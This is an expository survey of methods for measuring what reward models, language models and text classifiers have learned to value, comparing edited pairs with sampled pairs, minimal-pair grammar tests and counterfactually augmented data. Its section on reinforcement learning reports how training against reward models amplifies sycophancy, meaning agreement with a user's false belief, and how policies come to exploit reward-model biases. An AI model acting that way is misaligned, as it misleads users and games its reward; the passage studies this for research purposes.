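# Counterfactual edits and independent samples as evidence of what a model has learned to value

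## What edited pairs and sampled pairs each measure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the quality of the response. Developers of language models use reward models as a cheap substitute for human judgement. To train one, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit the reward model to these choices, often with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Here r is the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Developers use the scores to improve the responses of a second model, the policy, which writes what users see. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting point.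 Best-of-n selection draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

Developers don't specify exactly what a reward model should reward, so they have to find out after training. For instance, people who like thorough answers tend to pick long ones, and a reward model fitted to their choices may reward thoroughness, length, or some mixture. Investigators commonly check this in two ways. They can make an answer longer while changing as little else as possible, then compare the scores of the two versions, which form an edited pair. Or they can sample answers from a policy and compare the scores of long and short ones, which form sampled pairs. Both methods also work on policies, with the probability of an action or statement in place of the score.

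The two methods can give very different numbers for the same feature of the same model, and more data will not make them converge.

### Two formulas

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, write down both quantities. Let R(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and let A be a feature that a response either has (A = 1) or lacks (A = 0). For edited pairs, the strength of the reward model's preference for A is

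E over prompts x and pairs i of [ R(x, yᵢ with A) − R(x, yᵢ without A) ],

where the two versions of yᵢ differ only in A. For sampled responses it is

E over prompts x of [ mean R(x, y) among responses with A − mean R(x, y) among responses without A ],

where the policy supplies the responses. The edited formula subtracts the score of each text from the score of its own twin. In the sampled formula the two means come from different texts, which may differ in any number of ways besides A.

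Wang and colleagues call the sampled definition natural but use the edited one, because averages over all possible responses are hard to estimate accurately and responses with the feature may be very rare. Of the 17 features in the final test of their search for unknown biases, five appeared in 0.0% of the responses they sampled, including triple spaces between words and the closing phrase "Hope this helps!" Without responses that have the feature, an investigator cannot compute the sampled difference. Edited pairs can be flawed too, because the language model that makes the edits may change more than it should. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits and used rewriters from three companies, but they do not guarantee that each feature is free of other changes.

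The naive difference is a cruder version of the sampled comparison that ignores prompts. It pools all responses and subtracts the average score of those without the feature from the average score of those with it. The result reflects differences between prompts as well as between responses. If programming questions happen to draw long answers and high scores, the naive difference for length will be partly due to the prompts.

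### Potential outcomes and a worked example

The relevant vocabulary comes from statistics and epidemiology. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) use the example of Zeus, a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Zeus has two potential outcomes, one with the transplant and one without, and the transplant has a causal effect on him if the two differ. Only one of them happens, so the effect on an individual generally can't be measured. Researchers instead estimate the average effect over a population, which is the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody did.

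*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) applies the causal definition of a treatment effect to reward models. Each response has two potential versions, Y(1) with the feature and Y(0) without it, identical in every other respect. The average treatment effect is E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]. In medicine, the difficulty is that a doctor cannot observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Anyone with access to a reward model can score any text, so the difficulty is instead in writing the missing version, such as an answer that is longer but otherwise the same.

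An invented example shows how much the two methods' results can differ. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to a complete answer and adds 0.2 if the answer is long. Half of a policy's answers are long, and 80% of those are complete, compared with 30% of the short ones.

| Answer | Share of all answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Long and complete | 40% | 1.2 |
| Long and incomplete | 10% | 0.2 |
| Short and complete | 15% | 1.0 |
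| Short and incomplete | 35% | 0.0 |

Long answers average 1.0 and short ones 0.3, so an investigator who samples answers finds a difference of 0.7. An investigator who takes answers and pads them with empty words finds 0.2. Neither has made a mistake. The sampled difference splits into two parts:

sampled difference = effect of the feature on the texts that have it + the gap that would remain if those texts lost it.

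Here the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The 0.5 is due to confounding by completeness, which is more common among long answers. In the transplant data that Hernán and Robins use, 69% of the patients who received a heart were in critical condition, against 43% of the others, so a raw comparison of death rates makes the operation look worse than it is. Reber and colleagues point out that if the negative reviews in a dataset also have more typos, comparing average scores for positive and negative reviews measures sentiment and typos together, and can show a large "effect" of sentiment on a reward model that is completely insensitive to it.

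The average treatment effect has two narrower versions. The effect on the treated covers only texts that already have the feature, and corresponds to removing it. The effect on the untreated covers texts that lack the feature, and corresponds to adding it. In the table both are 0.2, because every long answer gets the same bonus. If only complete answers got the bonus for length, shortening the long answers would lower their reward by 0.16 on average, since 80% of them would lose 0.2, while padding the short answers would raise theirs by only 0.06. The average treatment effect would be 0.11. Reber and colleagues report that these quantities can also differ substantially for real reward models, so the direction of the edit matters. Wang and colleagues mostly compare an original response that lacks the feature with a rewrite that has it, so their estimate is close to the effect on the untreated.

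### Adjusting sampled texts, and overlap

Comparing long and short answers that are equally complete removes the confounding without any editing. Among complete answers in the table, long ones score 1.2 and short ones 1.0. Among incomplete answers, long ones score 0.2 and short ones 0.0. The difference is 0.2 in both cases, the same as the difference from padding an answer.

This works under two conditions. First, the investigator must have measured everything that correlates with length and affects the score. Hernán and Robins stress that no test on the data can confirm this. Second, texts with and without the feature must occur at every combination of the other features, a condition known as overlap, which they call positivity. If every long answer were complete and every short one incomplete, the sampled difference would be 1.2, and no number of samples could show how much of it was due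 to length and how much to completeness.

Overlap is especially hard to achieve with text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider how an email's politeness or rudeness affects how soon a reply comes. Adjusting for the full text violates overlap, even though it seems safest when nobody knows in advance which other aspects of the email matter. The text determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is either 0 or 1, and no polite email has a rude counterpart with the same words. Gui and Veitch address this by training a model to summarise each text, keeping what helps to predict the outcome and discarding what only reveals the treatment.

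In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) give an upper limit on the overlap between texts with and without the feature. If e is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when using a numerical summary of the texts to detect the feature, then at most e/α of the texts have an estimated chance of having it between α and 1 − α. So if a classifier errs on 1% of texts, at most a tenth of them have a chance between 10% and 90%, and the comparison rests on that tenth. A richer summary captures more confounders but leaves less overlap. For features that particular words define, they propose hiding those words before building the summary, so that "I loved this book!" becomes "I [MASK] this book!" Removing every trace of the feature would also remove confounders, which by definition help to predict it.

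Editing avoids most of this. Each edited text can be compared with its original, even if it combines features that the policy never produces together. However, the investigator has to decide what to change.

### Which change counts as lengthening

A rewriter can lengthen a short answer by padding it or by adding the content it lacks. If the rewriter always adds the missing content, the average for the short answers in the table rises from 0.3 to 1.2, a gain of 0.9. If only 80% of the rewritten answers are complete, the gain is 0.7, which is exactly the sampled difference. The sampled difference can therefore also be read as the effect of replacing a typical short answer with a typical long one.

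Hernán and Robins would say that "the effect of length" is too vague for us to decide whether it is 0.2, 0.7 or 0.9. In their example, Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49; if he gains it by eating more, he does not. The weight gain has a definite effect only once somebody specifies how he gains it. They add that complete precision is neither possible nor necessary. For example, a study of running need not record whether people run clockwise around the park.

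Reber and colleagues apply the point to the instructions given to a rewriter. "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" is a different intervention from the same sentence with "providing additional relevant information or clarification" added, and the two can have different effects. This kind of vagueness affects even experiments. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) notes that researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, such as descriptions of a political candidate, although they are interested in a feature inside the text, such as military service.

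Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that an effect does not need a specified intervention, and that obesity affects mortality whatever caused the obesity. He defines this effect by a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets body fat to a given level and leaves everything else intact, even if no doctor could carry it out. Similarly, people speak sensibly of the effect of tyre pressure on a bumpy ride, although they can change the pressure only through the volume, temperature or amount of gas.

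Pearl has the stronger argument in the invented example, because the score has a separate term for length, which is 0.2. A real reward model is harder to fit into the scheme. It computes its score from a string of words, and you can't lengthen a string without choosing which words to add. Its score may depend on something like a word count, as the ride depends on pressure, or only on the particular words. Until someone establishes the former, it seems safer here to follow Hernán and require any claim about the effect of length to include a description of the edit.

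Studies of text as a treatment define its effect in different ways. Neubrander and colleagues distinguish the effect of changing a feature while the other attributes stay fixed from the effect of assigning a label, as when an editor asks for a "positive" review and the writer changes other things too. Gui and Veitch define a "controlled direct effect", which excludes any influence through parts of the text where the feature interacts with other properties. They note that other definitions are possible.

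### How many pairs each method needs

Edited pairs have a statistical advantage that has nothing to do with confounding. Suppose scores have variance σ² with and without the feature, and the two scores in a pair have correlation ρ. The difference between them has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², so the average difference over n pairs has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

For independent samples, ρ is zero. Two versions of one answer share nearly everything that makes its score high or low, so their scores can be highly correlated. If ρ is 0.95, the variance of the score difference falls to a twentieth, and a twentieth as many pairs give the same precision. With σ = 1, a standard error of 0.05 for the mean difference requires 800 independent pairs or 40 edited ones.

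Crossover trials in medicine similarly give each patient both treatments in turn. Hernán and Robins warn that such trials assume the effect of one treatment does not carry over into the next period, which they find implausible for most of the treatments they study. Carryover is not a concern for a reward model with fixed weights, because it scores each text independently.

The advantage of edited pairs is not always a factor of twenty. Sampled responses to the same prompt resemble each other somewhat, and if their scores have a correlation of 0.5, an investigator needs a tenth as many edited pairs as sampled pairs, rather than a twentieth. The advantage grows when the feature is rare. If 1% of responses have the feature, an investigator must draw about 80,000 responses to find 800 that have it.

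But adding more pairs doesn't reduce bias. Suppose the rewriter also tidies the grammar whenever it adds the feature, and the reward model scores tidier grammar 0.1 higher. The estimate of the feature's effect will then be about 0.1 too high, and going from 40 pairs to 4,000 will only narrow the error bars around that value. Reber and colleagues try to cancel such off-target changes by rewriting each text twice. Unmeasured confounders cause a similar bias in sampled pairs, which a larger sample doesn't reduce either.

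### Three meanings of "value"

The claim that a reward model values length may mean that its score changes when only length changes. This is the average treatment effect, and edited pairs are the direct way to measure it. The effect is a property of the scoring function, and it can involve texts that hardly anyone would write. For example, Wang and colleagues found that a leading open reward model often gives higher scores to responses with redundant spaces between words. The model has this tendency even if no policy ever produces such a response.

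The claim may instead be about what explains the model's choices among the texts that do occur. A feature that never occurs explains none of these choices, however large its effect would be. In the table, knowing which answers are long accounts for 40% of the variance in scores, but the bonus for length generates only about 3% of it. Most of the variance comes from completeness, and length predicts scores mainly because long answers tend to be complete. Claims of this kind depend on how often features occur and how they occur together, so they need sampled texts and some adjustment to separate the features that affect scores from those that merely occur alongside them.

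Or the claim may be a prediction: train a policy against this reward model, and its answers will get longer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that happens. They assume an idealised form of reinforcement learning that maximises the score minus a penalty for departing from the original policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales, where β measures how hard the training pushes. For small β, the change in the share of responses with a given feature, on a given prompt, is approximately

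β × p(1 − p) × (mean score with the feature − mean score without it),

where p is the share before training. The last bracket is the sampled difference, with all its confounding. If every prompt resembles the table and β is 0.1, the share of long answers rises from 50% to about 51.7%. Now take away the bonus for length altogether. Padding an answer no longer changes its score, and an investigator with perfect edited pairs would report an effect of zero. The share of long answers still rises, to about 51.2%, because complete answers gain ground and most of them are long.

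The effect that edited pairs measure matters again when training is harder. As β grows without limit, the idealised policy puts all its weight on the highest-scoring answers. With the bonus, only long, complete answers get the highest score, so every answer ends up long. Without it, all complete answers tie for the highest score, and 73% of them are long. A bonus that generates 3% of the variance in scores therefore determines whether the policy still produces any short answers. Shapira and colleagues prove a related general result, that under strong optimisation a few responses with extreme scores can outweigh the averages and can even reverse the direction of the change.

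They also tested the prediction on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-n selection to an ordinary instruction-tuned policy. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This result is encouraging because the prediction held even though the 128 responses were written under explicit instructions to agree or to correct, and so only approximate what the policy would have written unprompted. The experiment tests only the direction of the change, not its size. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which studies how the temporary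 states of human raters affect reward models, also holds that the size of any such increase has to be measured.

The factor p(1 − p) in the formula explains why a feature can affect the score and still not spread. When almost no responses have the feature, p is close to zero and weak training has almost nothing to amplify. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own findings, since a policy may never learn some of the biases they uncovered if the texts that show them are too unlike what it would write. They still think these biases are worth knowing about, because it is hard to predict which will appear during optimisation.

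## Minimal pairs in grammar and machine translation

Linguists study grammar with minimal pairs, a strict kind of edited pair. "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" differ only in the form of the verb, and only the first is grammatical, so a speaker who reliably prefers it knows something about agreement between subjects and verbs. The test also works on a language model, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. The sentence's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence scores higher, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right.

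Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) introduced the method for neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They took sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probability of the verb form that occurred with that of its counterpart, such as "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Their language model erred on only 6.8% of sentences, but most of the sentences were easy. A network given only the nouns and trained to predict the verb's number was right about 95% of the time. The language model did much worse when a noun of the opposite number, like "cabinet", stood between subject and verb. A far larger model from Google still erred on 28.5% of sentences with one such noun. These sentences are rare, so a random sample of natural sentences had mostly hidden this weakness.

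*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to much of English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Linguists wrote templates, and a script fills them with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000. Warstadt and colleagues chose artificial sentences to get enough unacceptable examples and to control everything except the contrast under test. They note that flipping verbs in Wikipedia sentences works only for agreement. The script occasionally produces oddities like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but they argue that both versions are then equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. As a check, 20 people judged each of five pairs per set, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs. Individual judgements agreed with it 88.6% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-2, the best model in the study, scored 81.5%.

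### What pairing removes

The probability of a sentence depends on what it says as well as on its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, formalise this. Let s be the grammatical way to express a message m, s′ its ungrammatical twin, and ε the small probability of an error when someone puts a message into words. Under their assumptions,

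log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + a constant.

When two sentences carry the same message and only one has a grammatical error, subtracting their log probabilities cancels the effect of the message and leaves the effect of the error. If the messages differ, that difference can outweigh the grammar. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

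Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3-70B on paired sentences and found an accuracy of about 80%. They then pooled the sentences, added others, and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by probability. Even with corrections for length and word frequency, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Most of the pooled sentences came from pairs, so the grammatical and ungrammatical groups contained similar messages. The overlap in their scores is therefore largely due to noise from the variety of messages, which pairing cancels, rather than confounding.

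Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued that if probability revealed grammatical knowledge, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model that has learned the grammar should fail this test. The reply seems right, but a model with no grammar would fail it too, so the evidence for grammatical knowledge has to come from minimal pairs.

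### Two habits that translation systems do not have

Investigators of machine translation use the same method. They give a system a source sentence and compare the probability of a correct translation with that of a version containing an error. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, asked whether the results predict what a system writes when it translates freely. To find out, they tested two hypotheses about English–German systems that they had good reason to think false:

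- The systems often write the vague placeholder "Ding" ("thing") in place of other nouns.
- The systems tend to use the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative, a hypercorrection that some German speakers make.

Both habits are rare in the training data, and Vamvas and Sennrich found them very rare in actual machine translations. For comparison, they tested two errors that systems do make, dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

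They made each test set by editing human reference translations, for example by replacing a random noun with "Ding" or changing a dative to a genitive. They trained three copies of each of two kinds of system. The larger, with 270 million parameters, learned from 42.9 million sentence pairs. The smaller, with 51 million, was "distilled", meaning it learned from the larger system's translations instead of human ones.

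Vamvas and Sennrich suspected that the human references were too unlike what the systems would write. They measured the gap as

discrepancy = average over source sentences of [ score(Ŷ) − max(score(Y correct), score(Y edited)) ],

where Ŷ is the system's own translation and the score is the average log-probability per token. They then built a second version of each test set from translations by four commercial systems, edited in the same way.

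| Error | References | Discrepancy: large / distilled | Accuracy: large / distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun (false hypothesis) | Human | 1.2 / 2.5 | 99.1% / 94.7% |
| | Machine | 0.3 / 0.7 | 99.9% / 98.7% |
| Hypercorrect genitive (false hypothesis) | Human | 1.3 / 2.7 | 95.4% / 91.2% |
| | Machine | 0.4 / 1.1 | 99.9% / 99.6% |
| Dropped "un-" (real error) | Human | 1.3 / 2.7 | 94.0% / 78.3% |
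| | Machine | 0.3 / 0.7 | 96.7% / 93.9% |
| Omitted clause (real error) | Human | 1.3 / 2.8 | 75.5% / 71.3% |
| | Machine | 0.3 / 0.7 | 87.7% / 86.3% |

The distilled systems ranked the wrong genitive above the correct dative in 8.8% of pairs with human references, but in only 0.4% with machine references. The systems hardly ever make this mistake, so an investigator who took the 8.8% as evidence of a habit would be wrong. Accuracy also rises with machine references for the real errors, but a gap of 12 to 14 points remains for omitted clauses, as expected if systems do omit clauses.

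The two versions of a test set do not contain the same sentences, however. Vamvas and Sennrich kept a machine translation only if they could check it automatically against the human one, and machine translations often avoid the relevant prepositions. The released test set for the genitive has 635 examples with machine references, against 3,404 with human ones. The remaining sentences may be easier, so the rise from 91.2% to 99.6% doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. Vamvas and Sennrich accept this selection bias because they aim to approximate what a system would write, which is reasonable for predicting behaviour.

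### Why a ranking can suggest a false habit

In one of their scored examples, the source sentence says that a committee wanted to vote on an appointment. A distilled system's own translation scores −0.09 per token, equivalent to a probability of about 91% for each token. The human translation uses less predictable German words for "committee" and "appointment" and scores −3.61. Replacing its word for "appointment" with "Ding" raises the score to −2.34, so the pair counts as an error, even though the system would not have used the word that "Ding" replaced. In the pair made from a machine translation, which uses the expected words, the correct version scores −0.09 and the version with "Ding" scores −1.25.

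In an example for the genitive, the correct human version scores −2.58 and the hypercorrect version scores −2.55. This near tie counts as a full error. The system's own translation scores −0.11 and avoids the problem by using "and" where the human translator wrote "together with". If each sentence has ten tokens, the hypercorrect version is about 40 billion times less probable than the system's own translation.

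A ranking depends only on which of two probabilities is higher, and both can be negligible. An error occurs regularly in free generation only if the system is likely to write both the error and the words leading up to it, but in a forced choice the investigator supplies those words. Text is on-policy if the model would plausibly produce it in a given context, and off-policy otherwise. The human references were further off-policy for the distilled systems, which had never trained on human translations. The same concern applies to sentences that an investigator inserts into a model's written reasoning.

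*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018) had already warned that such a test shows only whether the reference is more probable than the edited variant. Forced-choice scores can also overstate a system's ability. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) describes models that translate whole documents and are extremely good at choosing between a correct and an incorrect pronoun, yet fail to produce the correct one when they translate.

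Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-generated text for predicting what a system will write, and human-written pairs for testing its robustness. The 91.2% is informative for users who require particular terminology or correct the translation as it is produced, because the system must then continue from words it would not have produced itself. Vamvas and Sennrich also interpret tests on nonsensical sentences, including some of those in BLiMP, as tests of robustness.

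### Counting verbs equally or by probability

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, separate the two questions by weighting the verbs differently. Earlier tests of agreement tried only a few verbs in each sentence. Newman and colleagues tried about a thousand. For each verb ℓ in a context c, they compared the probability of the correct form ℓ₊ with that of the incorrect form ℓ₋. Their first measure is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable, with every verb counting equally. It tests whether the model applies the rule systematically. The second is

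Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [ P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c) ],

with both sums over all the verbs. This is the probability that the model conjugates correctly, given that it produces one of these forms.

In their toy example, the only possible verbs after "The keys to the cabinet" are "be" and "exist". The model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", but it also gives "exists" a higher probability than "exist". The two correct forms have a total probability of 0.7. Testing only "be" gives a score of 100%, while the equal weighting gives 50% and the probability weighting gives 70%.

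The four models tested, including GPT-2, did better on verbs to which they gave high probability. On sentences with one type of relative clause, BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, scored over 94% on the verbs that made up the top 90% of its probability and under 80% on those in the bottom 0.001%. The choice of verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. The standard test has only three verbs, and BERT got one of them wrong in "The senators that the skater ___ are young", giving "like" a higher probability than "likes". It correctly conjugated the verbs to which it gave the highest probability, such as "meet" and "see". Weighting verbs by probability requires no new texts or sampling, but it does require a short list of possible continuations, which is seldom available for whole responses.

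### Current models and natural sentences

The models in the 2021 studies are now outdated. Current models make few errors on English pairs, and researchers have moved to other languages and to pairs made from natural text. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, edited sentences from grammatically annotated collections to make 128,321 agreement pairs in 101 languages. The best two of the 42 models tested averaged 90.2% accuracy across all languages and about 99% on English.

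Natural sentences are more varied than sentences built from templates. In *RuBLiMP*, Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) made 45,000 Russian minimal pairs by editing sentences from Wikipedia, news and books. They counted 24,600 syntactic patterns, compared with 70 in the Russian part of an earlier template-based benchmark. They also removed sentences that the models had probably seen in training, because a model could give a memorised sentence a higher probability than its edited version regardless of what it knew about grammar.

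But natural text is not necessarily on-policy. Jumelet and colleagues found that the less probable a grammatical sentence was under a model, the smaller its margin over the edited version. They also found that post-training, which turns a model into a chat assistant, lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on average. Post-training also changes what a model would write, which may leave the test sentences further from it, so the drop need not mean that assistants write worse grammar.

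Editing a natural sentence does not always make it ungrammatical. In Turkish, for example, a plural subject can take a singular verb, so changing the verb from plural to singular may not create an error. Jumelet and colleagues therefore used corpus counts to check that a language enforces agreement before they made pairs. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested words such as "anymore", which is fine in "She does not drink milk anymore" but not in "She drinks milk anymore". People audited samples in 17 languages, and 9.6% of their judgements were that a pair lacked the intended contrast. In English the rate was 30%, which Güven and colleagues attribute to edited sentences that have a second, grammatical reading. The samples deliberately included the pairs on which models most strongly preferred the "wrong" sentence, so the rate for the whole benchmark was probably lower. The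 flagged pairs were then corrected or discarded.

The twelve multilingual models averaged 92.0% accuracy across 33 languages, and all exceeded 98% on English. The best, Google's Gemma-3-27B, averaged 97.9%. Some of this success may come from familiar word sequences, since a simple model that looks at no more than five words at a time got 63.2% of the pairs right. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that this model got right and 87.7% on the rest. For Gemma-3-27B the gap was only 2.8 points, so word sequences explain little of its score.

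*FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that models are still less accurate on some contrasts when the words are rarer, which fits what Newman and colleagues found for unlikely verbs. However, human accuracy falls on the same contrasts. In a yes-or-no version of the test, the models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points on all the pairs that people had judged, but by 4.2 points on those where at least two of three native speakers chose the intended sentence. Some of the models' apparent weakness on rare words therefore comes from bad pairs.

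Forced choice and free generation can still give different results. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small, child-like language models with rewards based on how caregivers respond to children. The rewards affected what the models wrote but not their accuracy on minimal pairs. One explanation in the study is that the benchmarks cover classic grammatical contrasts, which overlap only partly with the errors common in children's speech. The models may also have learned to write the kinds of utterance that earned rewards without learning a more general rule. Reinforcement learning can make grammatical sentences more frequent by shifting probability between kinds of sentence, without changing which sentence in a minimal pair is more probable.

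## Edited film and restaurant reviews in text classifiers

Grammar tests use edited pairs only to examine a finished model. Researchers who build text classifiers also train on such pairs, hoping the model will learn what distinguishes the two versions. They call this counterfactual data augmentation. Much of the early work concerned sentiment, meaning whether a review is favourable. The classifiers are small and old by current standards, but like reward models, they learn from human labels and can pick up anything that happens to correlate with those labels.

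### Film reviews revised to reverse the verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, started from IMDb, a collection of 50,000 positive and negative film reviews. They excluded the longest fifth, drew 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive, and paid crowdworkers $0.65 for each revision. They told workers to revise the review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. Some workers changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, and others put quotation marks around praise to suggest sarcasm.

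Two workers revised each review. Kaushik and colleagues read all the revisions, rejected about 2%, and kept one at random for each original. This left 2,440 pairs: 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Of the positions that at least one worker changed, both changed an average of 25.5%, and 16.2% in the longest reviews. So there are many ways to reverse a review's verdict with few changes, and each pair reflects one worker's choice.

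The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews for three of the five kinds of model the researchers trained. The first is a linear model whose input records which words occur but not their order. The second is an LSTM, a network that processes words in sequence. The third is BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of general text.

| Training reviews | Linear: original / revised | LSTM: original / revised | BERT: original / revised |
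|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% / 60.9% | 86.3% / 68.0% | 93.2% / 88.3% |

The linear model scores 80% on original reviews and no better than chance on revised ones. Training it on eleven times as much original data raises its score on revised reviews only to 60.9%. Training it on both original and revised reviews raises that score to 87.3%, but its score on original reviews is 1.4 points lower than when it is trained on an equal amount of original data. That difference is uncertain because, with 488 test reviews, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. BERT's score drops much less on revised reviews, perhaps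 because the accidental patterns did not hold in the larger body of text it had learned from.

The 51% accuracy shows which features the model relies on, which matters when those features stop correlating with the label. It does not predict accuracy on natural reviews, because nobody naturally writes reviews by reversing the opinions in somebody else's. On natural IMDb reviews, the model is right four times in five. Kaushik and colleagues tested the effect of changing the data on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. In 14 of 15 comparisons, models trained on original and edited reviews beat models trained on the same number of reviews, all original. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

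### Why the pairs weaken accidental correlations

The words that the linear model treated as strong evidence included "romantic", for a positive review, and "horror", for a negative one. Suppose that "horror" occurs in 100 of the original reviews, 70 of them negative. Workers reverse the verdict but have no reason to change the word, so in the revised set it occurs in 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones. In the combined set it occurs 100 times with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. The same arithmetic applies to every word that workers leave unchanged, including accidental cues that nobody has thought of. A model trained only on revised reviews does badly on the originals because it has learned the accidental correlations in reverse.

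The words that workers do change are a different matter. To make a review positive they often inserted "great" and "amazing" and removed "bad" and "worst", so these words still predict the label in the combined data. Kaushik and colleagues would count this as a success, because such words express the opinion. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set a stricter standard. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a scathing review, so in a test of language understanding no single word should carry any information about the label. For two balanced labels, this means

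P(y = 1 | word i occurs) = 0.5 for every word i.

Gardner et al. (2021) call a task a competency problem if no single word is evidence for either label on its own, and they argue that people almost never produce data that meets this condition. In their model, a person draws examples from a source that does meet it, but discards a negative example containing word i with probability rᵢ. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then 1/(2 − rᵢ), which is two thirds if the person discards half of the negative ones. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't move this share towards a half, and it makes even slight imbalances detectable. If a word occurs with positive labels 52% of the time, the deviation from a half is 0.4 standard errors after 100 occurrences and 4 after 10,000.

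The stricter standard suits tests of understanding better than it suits everyday classifiers. Gardner and colleagues themselves say that using "amazing" as a cue is helpful if the aim is only to sort reviews accurately. Ordinary test sets don't separate models that understand reviews from models that only sort them accurately. They come from the same source as the training data and contain the same accidental patterns, so a model that relies on those patterns still scores well.

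Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small changes to test examples and record the correct label for each new version. The resulting contrast sets show whether a model changes its answer when the correct answer changes. Random samples rarely reveal this, because two independently written texts almost never differ in just one respect.

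Edited examples can also have accidental correlations, depending on how often the edits reverse the label. Under strong assumptions of independence, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues prove that edits to biased data remove a word's correlation with the label if the label changes in half the edited examples containing that word. In the contrast set for BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median rate of label changes was 43%, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable correlation with the answer. In the contrast set for IMDb, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews taken alone had correlations as strong as those in the originals. This is consistent with the "horror" example, where the correlations balance only when both versions are present.

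### Features that editors leave alone

The same balancing can make a model ignore a feature that matters. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It implies the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, numbers occur equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore them as it does "horror".

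They make this precise with a linear model in which the label y is 1 or −1. Robust features have mean yμᵣ in every setting, while spurious features have mean yμₛ in the training data but no relation to the label elsewhere. A least-squares model trained on unedited data uses both kinds, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. An ideal edit reverses the label and moves all the robust features to the average of the opposite class. When the original and edited examples are combined, the spurious features have zero covariance with the label, so the model gives them no weight. If the edit moves only some of the robust features, the model gives the others no weight for the same reason.

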